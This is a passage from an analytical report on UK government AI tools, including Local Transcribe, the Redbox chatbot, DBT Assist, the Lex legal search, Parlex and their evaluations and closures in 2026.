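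Justice Transcribe had 12,000 users in September, but the ministry was still preparing its transparency record. The ministry is also piloting AI-generated notes of interviews for pre-sentence reports, which help courts decide sentences. Practitioners review the notes first, but a mistake they miss could affect how long someone spends in prison.

### Local Transcribe

The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is now developing Minute for councils as Local Transcribe. Its *Introducing Local AI* (2026) announced the team responsible in March, and its *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) set out the team's plans in July. Local Transcribe will start with housing, and Birmingham, Haringey, Hart, Maidstone and Trafford councils are helping to design it. Housing officers need a tool that records on a phone during home visits and works without a signal, and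 MHCLG expects social workers to need the same.

Officers will have to review all AI-written text before it reaches a case record. MHCLG also plans continuous automated tests of transcription accuracy, summary quality and bias. These could reveal patterns that no single officer would notice, such as more mistakes with certain accents. MHCLG is looking for partner councils with a range of regional dialects.

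According to MHCLG's *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026), Local Transcribe will also draft personalised housing plans, which set out steps to help someone who is homeless or at risk of it. Officers will then have to check that the plan suits the person, as well as that the summary is accurate.

MHCLG planned to run a private beta with a few councils in late 2026 and to reach about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of March 2027. Housing services in all English councils could start joining in spring 2027 at the earliest, if the trials go well.

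The private beta had probably not begun by late November 2026. MHCLG's blog *The Local AI team* had not reported a launch by mid-November, and a few days later MHCLG's *Use AI to improve local services* still described the tool as "being built".

When the LGA asked the 22 pilot councils how they would like to continue with Minute, 41% preferred central government to host it and 23% preferred open-source code that they could run themselves. Another 9% wanted a different council to host it, and 27% had no strong preference or were unsure. None chose a commercial host.

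The sample is small (41% is nine councils), and every council in it had volunteered for a free government tool. The question was only about who should host Minute, so the answers don't show that councils refuse to buy commercial transcription tools. There is still a good case for sharing. Computer Weekly's *Labour puts Humphrey AI to work for council admin* reported that a government review found England's 320 councils negotiate separately with big technology companies, often for the same products.

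Councils have had access to Minute's open-source code since October 2025, but i.AI has closed its own Minute service to new councils and departments, so councils that were not in the pilot must wait for a central service. One pilot council told the LGA that it didn't have the skills to run the open-source version. Until at least spring 2027, councils outside the pilot that lack those skills will in practice have to buy a commercial tool or go without. Some of those that buy one may see little reason to switch when Local Transcribe opens.

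## Redbox, Parlex and Lex: a chatbot and two research tools

Redbox, the Humphrey chatbot, gave central government officials secure access to LLMs before most departments could buy it from commercial suppliers. By the end of 2025 they could, and i.AI closed Redbox. Parlex, which searched the parliamentary record, closed a few months later. Lex, which searches the law, is still running.

### What Redbox did

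Civil servants could ask Redbox questions, including about documents they uploaded. They used it to summarise papers, shorten speeches, turn rough notes into sentences and redraft text in a different tone. Its main attraction was security. According to the transparency record that DSIT published in April 2025, the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT, and Redbox was the only LLM officials could use for documents marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, a marking for routine government information that needs extra care.

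Users chose between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and Google's Gemini. The choice mattered most for long documents, because the GPT models could take in roughly 96,000 words at once, the Claude models 150,000 and Gemini 750,000.

i.AI added as little as it could, and described Redbox as "the thinnest possible wrapper" around the models. The team had found that detailed built-in instructions helped with some tasks but produced confusing answers to others. A thin wrapper is also easy to replace. Once a supplier offered its own model with similar security, Redbox had little left that was unique except the choice between models.

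Redbox turned every document into plain text, so it ignored pictures and could lose tables and footnotes. It couldn't search the internet, and i.AI worried that people would use it like a search engine and get unreliable answers. i.AI also listed the risk that untrained users would do something harmful, but it was still developing the training when Redbox already had 2,000 users. i.AI told users to check every answer and not to upload personal information.

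DSIT's record reports that Redbox passed i.AI's own testing but gives no accuracy figures. An outside study, Global Government Forum's *Digital Leaders Study 2024*, tried Redbox on ten transcripts in July 2024 and judged the answers generally good, with some poorer ones.

### Chats that nobody could retrieve

Redbox stored what users entered for 30 days on UK servers, and even administrators couldn't open it. This protected officials' privacy but made it hard for anyone else to find out how they used the tool. In April 2025 New Scientist reported that thousands of civil servants were using Redbox while departments said they kept no record of the prompts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). Jon Baines, a data protection specialist at the law firm, told the magazine he was surprised that the government couldn't retrieve them.

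The two accounts are consistent if the prompts existed for a month but nobody had a way to read them. This doesn't easily explain how i.AI's developers reviewed user-rated responses every month, as DSIT says they did. Perhaps Redbox stored rated responses separately.

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT), which ran its own version of Redbox, instead kept a copy of every interaction, which staff with permission could read. This gives officials less privacy but lets a department investigate a bad answer or respond to a request for information.

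### Two hours a week

Redbox had 2,000 users in February 2025 and was gaining about 150 a week. According to the Incubator for AI, it eventually reached more than 6,000 users, who sent 1.3 million messages in 150,000 chats. That is about 25 chats per user. The UK government's lower figure of 5,330 users "at its peak" probably counts people using it at one time rather than everyone who ever used it.

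Most of the civil service never had Redbox. In May 2025 it was available in DSIT, the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's Office, and DBT ran its own copy, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Government Departments* (Clark, 2025).

i.AI tested Redbox with 282 users, and the results suggested that it saved time for 89% of them. Vallance told the House of Lords that 269 people had named the task they used it for most, and that their median saving on that task was two hours a week.

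These are users' own estimates, with no comparison group. Someone who remembers how quickly Redbox wrote a first draft may forget the time spent correcting it, and people who found it useless had probably stopped using it before the survey. But the figure covers only each person's main task, so it could miss some savings.

The Department for Business and Trade planned a more thorough study of its version. The department's *Understanding the evaluation's role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025) describes surveys before and after people got access, and a week-long diary of how they used the tool. A diary still relies on people's judgement, but they record how long a task took while they still remember it.

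### Was Copilot a better choice?

i.AI announced the closure on 23 October 2025 and retired the code that December. The government's reason was that large companies now offered secure LLMs inside software officials already used, often as part of existing deals. Microsoft's Copilot works inside Word and Outlook, for example, so nobody has to copy text into a separate chatbot. Redbox's engineers moved to other projects, and i.AI passed on what it had learned to the team building GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the public.

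To support the switch, the government cited a trial in which Copilot saved officials two weeks a year. The trial gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations, who saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to a ministerial answer published by UK Parliament. Over a five-day week, that is 2 hours and 10 minutes, almost the same as the two hours for Redbox.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is an average across all of a person's work and the other is a median for one task. Both also have the weakness of relying on self-reports. The Government Digital Service used computer records to measure how often people used Copilot, but relied on a survey, feedback forms and five focus groups to learn about their experiences. Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report* reports that 82% of participants wanted to keep using AI tools and 17% said they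 saved no time.

So nothing in the published figures suggests that Copilot saved more time than Redbox. In April 2025 DSIT said it was evaluating the two products together, but the closure announcement cited no result from that evaluation. The better argument for switching was that the government no longer needed to maintain its own chatbot. i.AI had been releasing a new version of Redbox more than once a week.

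### DBT Assist

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) kept its version of Redbox. It had started from i.AI's code in 2024 and had the tool running within a month, with help from i.AI staff. By February 2025 about 200 people were in the trial and about 50 used Redbox each day. The department said in its transparency record, *DBT*, that it wanted features i.AI's version lacked, such as comparing documents, accepting audio and connecting to the department's own data.

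DBT's program did much more processing around the language model than Redbox did. It first worked out whether the user wanted a summary, a search or a conversation. It then found the relevant passages in the user's documents and gave them to Claude 3 Sonnet, which wrote an answer with citations. DBT's users got more help with each task than Redbox's users, but they had less choice because Claude 3 Sonnet was the only model DBT offered for writing answers.

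*From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how DBT renamed the tool DBT Assist and moved it further from general chat. Users now pick a tool for a particular job. Submissions Checker looks for weak arguments and evidence in papers for ministers, and InvestLens finds information about companies in internal databases. A third tool, for trade negotiations, was in development.

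That seems a sensible response to Copilot. Microsoft has little reason to build a checker for one department's ministerial papers, and Copilot can't search DBT's company data unless DBT connects the two. DBT has published praise from a policy adviser who used Submissions Checker, but that is weak evidence that the tools justify their cost. Running them takes a permanent team, and some of DBT's team were contractors during the trial. The department has since become the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and Apolitical's *DBT Assist* reports that the tool has kept its old name.

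### How Lex finds a law

Redbox answered questions about text the user supplied, while Lex helps users who don't know which text they need. Lex covers 1.5 million sections of legislation, going back to 1267, and 63,000 court cases from the National Archives.

Lex uses semantic search, which looks for passages with a similar meaning to the question and doesn't need the same words. Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, gives the example "Tell me about legislation on flying drones near airports". With an AI assistant connected to Lex, the search could run like this:

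1. The official types the question, and the assistant sends a search to Lex.
2. Lex converts the search into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It compares this list with the embeddings of the sections in its database and returns the closest matches. A good result would be article 94A of the Air Navigation Order 2016, which restricts flights near certain airports.
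4. The assistant summarises the article and cites it.
5. The official opens the article and checks the wording, and whether it is still in force.

The order refers to "unmanned aircraft" and "aerodromes", so a keyword search for "drones" and "airports" could miss it. Semantic search can find it because the embeddings of these terms are close together.

Cosine similarity is a common measure of closeness. The program multiplies the matching numbers in two lists, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose each had only two, with (3, 4) for the question, (4, 3) for the drone rule and (4, −3) for a rule about fishing. All three have a length of 5, so the drone rule scores (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96 and the fishing rule scores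 (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0.

The search always finds a closest match, even when no law answers the question, so DBT's chatbot excluded passages that scored below 0.65. Even a high score shows only that a passage is about the right subject. The answer to a legal question may be in an exception elsewhere in the same Act, or in a later law that changed the Act.

Lex Graph, which i.AI described in May 2025, could help with this problem by mapping the connections between pieces of legislation. Someone who finds one relevant law can follow its links to others, including ones whose wording is too different for semantic search to find.

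i.AI first presented Lex in August 2024 as a tool for the lawyers who draft legislation. It later opened Lex to the public through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it searches. Users can connect Copilot or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and let that write the answer.

i.AI has published less about how well Lex works. By June 2026 the Incubator for AI had posted evaluations of Consult and of Extract, a separate tool for digitising planning documents, but none of Lex, Redbox or Parlex. A fair test of Lex would take questions that lawyers had already answered and count how often it found every section they relied on.

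### Parlex and the "vibe check"

Parlex applied the same kind of search to Parliament. Officials could look up what an MP had said on a subject, follow a debate or get a daily email on chosen topics. They could also ask GPT-4o to summarise the results, with links to the original speeches. Ministers' offices used it to prepare for debates, and teams taking a bill through Parliament used it to see what MPs thought of the bill.

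When DSIT published its transparency record for Parlex in December 2025, the tool's data from Hansard, the official report of debates, went back only to 2020. Written questions went back to 2014. A search of debates would therefore have missed the arguments over Brexit between 2016 and 2019, although the government advertised Parlex as covering decades of debate. The Incubator for AI lists committee hearings among the material Parlex could search, but they are not in DSIT's list of data sources.

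Press coverage concentrated on a bolder use of Parlex. The Decoder's *UK government building AI suite nicknamed "Humphrey" to modernize public services* reported that it could perform a "parliamentary vibe check" to warn ministers of opposition from their own MPs. The Incubator for AI (i.AI) encouraged this idea in *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis*, where it promised insight into how Parliament might react to a policy "if it were debated tomorrow".

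DSIT later played this down. In a written answer, *Government* (Murray, 2025), the digital government minister Ian Murray told Parliament that Parlex was a search and analysis tool and involved no new forecasting system. According to its "about" page, Parlex was not intended to predict the outcome of bills.

The cautious description is better. Past speeches can show that an MP has opposed something similar before, but they are much less informative about MPs who rarely speak or who criticise a bill and then vote for it out of party loyalty. i.AI could have tested the forecasts by giving Parlex only the speeches made before an old bill appeared and comparing its summary with what MPs then did, but it has published no such test.

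The published evidence on time savings comes from interviews with three users. They took one to three minutes to research a parliamentarian with Parlex and estimated that it would otherwise take 30 to 60 minutes. A saving like that is believable for a search tool, but three users are too few to establish the typical saving.

i.AI rolled out Parlex to the Cabinet Office and No 10 in November 2025. DSIT gave the number of registered pilot users as about 400 in December, and i.AI later reported more than 700 active users.

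### Parliament MCP

i.AI also released part of this work as open source, under the name Parliament MCP. The initials stand for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI assistants to outside data and software. Without a standard, developers would have to write a separate connection for every combination of assistant and database.

Parliament MCP is a server, a program that answers requests from other programs. It gives a connected assistant a list of searches the assistant can run. If an official asks what MPs have said about school meals, the assistant chooses a search and sends it to the server, which returns extracts from the parliamentary record. The assistant then uses the extracts to write an answer. The Incubator for AI added semantic search to Parliament's own data, so the extracts don't have to contain the words "school meals".

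This keeps the most distinctive part of Parlex and relies on commercial assistants for the chat interface, much as Lex does. But, as with Minute's code, someone still has to run it, which includes adding about 500 pages of debates each day.

### The closures of April 2026

In a letter dated 1 April 2026, five months after the rollout to No 10, Murray announced that Parlex had closed. Parliament published the letter three weeks later as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that the letter also listed Redbox, which had already closed, and Caddy and Medguard, two projects outside the original Humphrey package.

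i.AI's website was slow to reflect this. It still listed Parlex in July, with no mention of the closure, and in September the Incubator for AI still featured Caddy and Medguard on its home page. The change of plan seems to have been quick as well. The government's digital roadmap, published in January, had made Humphrey the centrepiece of its work on AI prototypes, as Civil Service World's *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* reported.

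Murray wrote that the pilots had succeeded but that "several of these are now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". He wanted the engineers to work on "frontline big bets" in areas such as social housing and education. In June, Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) described a similar, wider move from many experiments to a smaller number of large projects, run closely with departments.

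With about 60 people, i.AI can't improve a chatbot as fast as Microsoft or Google, and engineers who work on one have less time for tools that no company will build. Tools with few users are also expensive per user. One engineer working on Parlex for a year, at the £163,000 estimated earlier, would have cost about £230 for each of its 700 users. A team that runs experiments should expect to close many of them, and keeping them open out of pride wastes more money. Redbox gave thousands of officials an approved LLM while they waited for something better, and that may have been enough to justify it.

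However, officials could no longer choose between three companies' models after Redbox closed. A department that relies on Copilot has to accept Microsoft's prices and choice of models, and leaving becomes harder as staff build their work around the product. The National Audit Office's *Public services can benefit from government improving how it works* warned that the government needs to rethink how it deals with technology companies "that are bigger than governments themselves". A working alternative, even one with few users, would help the government negotiate with them.

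The closures may also have wasted money. The government paid to build Parlex, get it through security and data protection checks and introduce it to No 10, then closed it within months. It has not published the total cost of Parlex or Redbox, so outsiders cannot compare the spending with the hours saved. Officials who learn a new tool and then lose it may be less willing to try the next one.

The government's argument for closing Redbox is stronger than the argument for keeping it. A general chatbot was always likely to lose to products built into officials' email and word processors, and the government can protect its choice of supplier through its contracts without maintaining a chatbot. The case for closing Parlex is weaker. Murray wrote that "several" of the pilots had been superseded, and a general assistant replaces Parlex only if it can search the parliamentary record as well as Parlex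 does. Parliament MCP could provide that search much more cheaply than a full product, but only if a public body agrees to run it.
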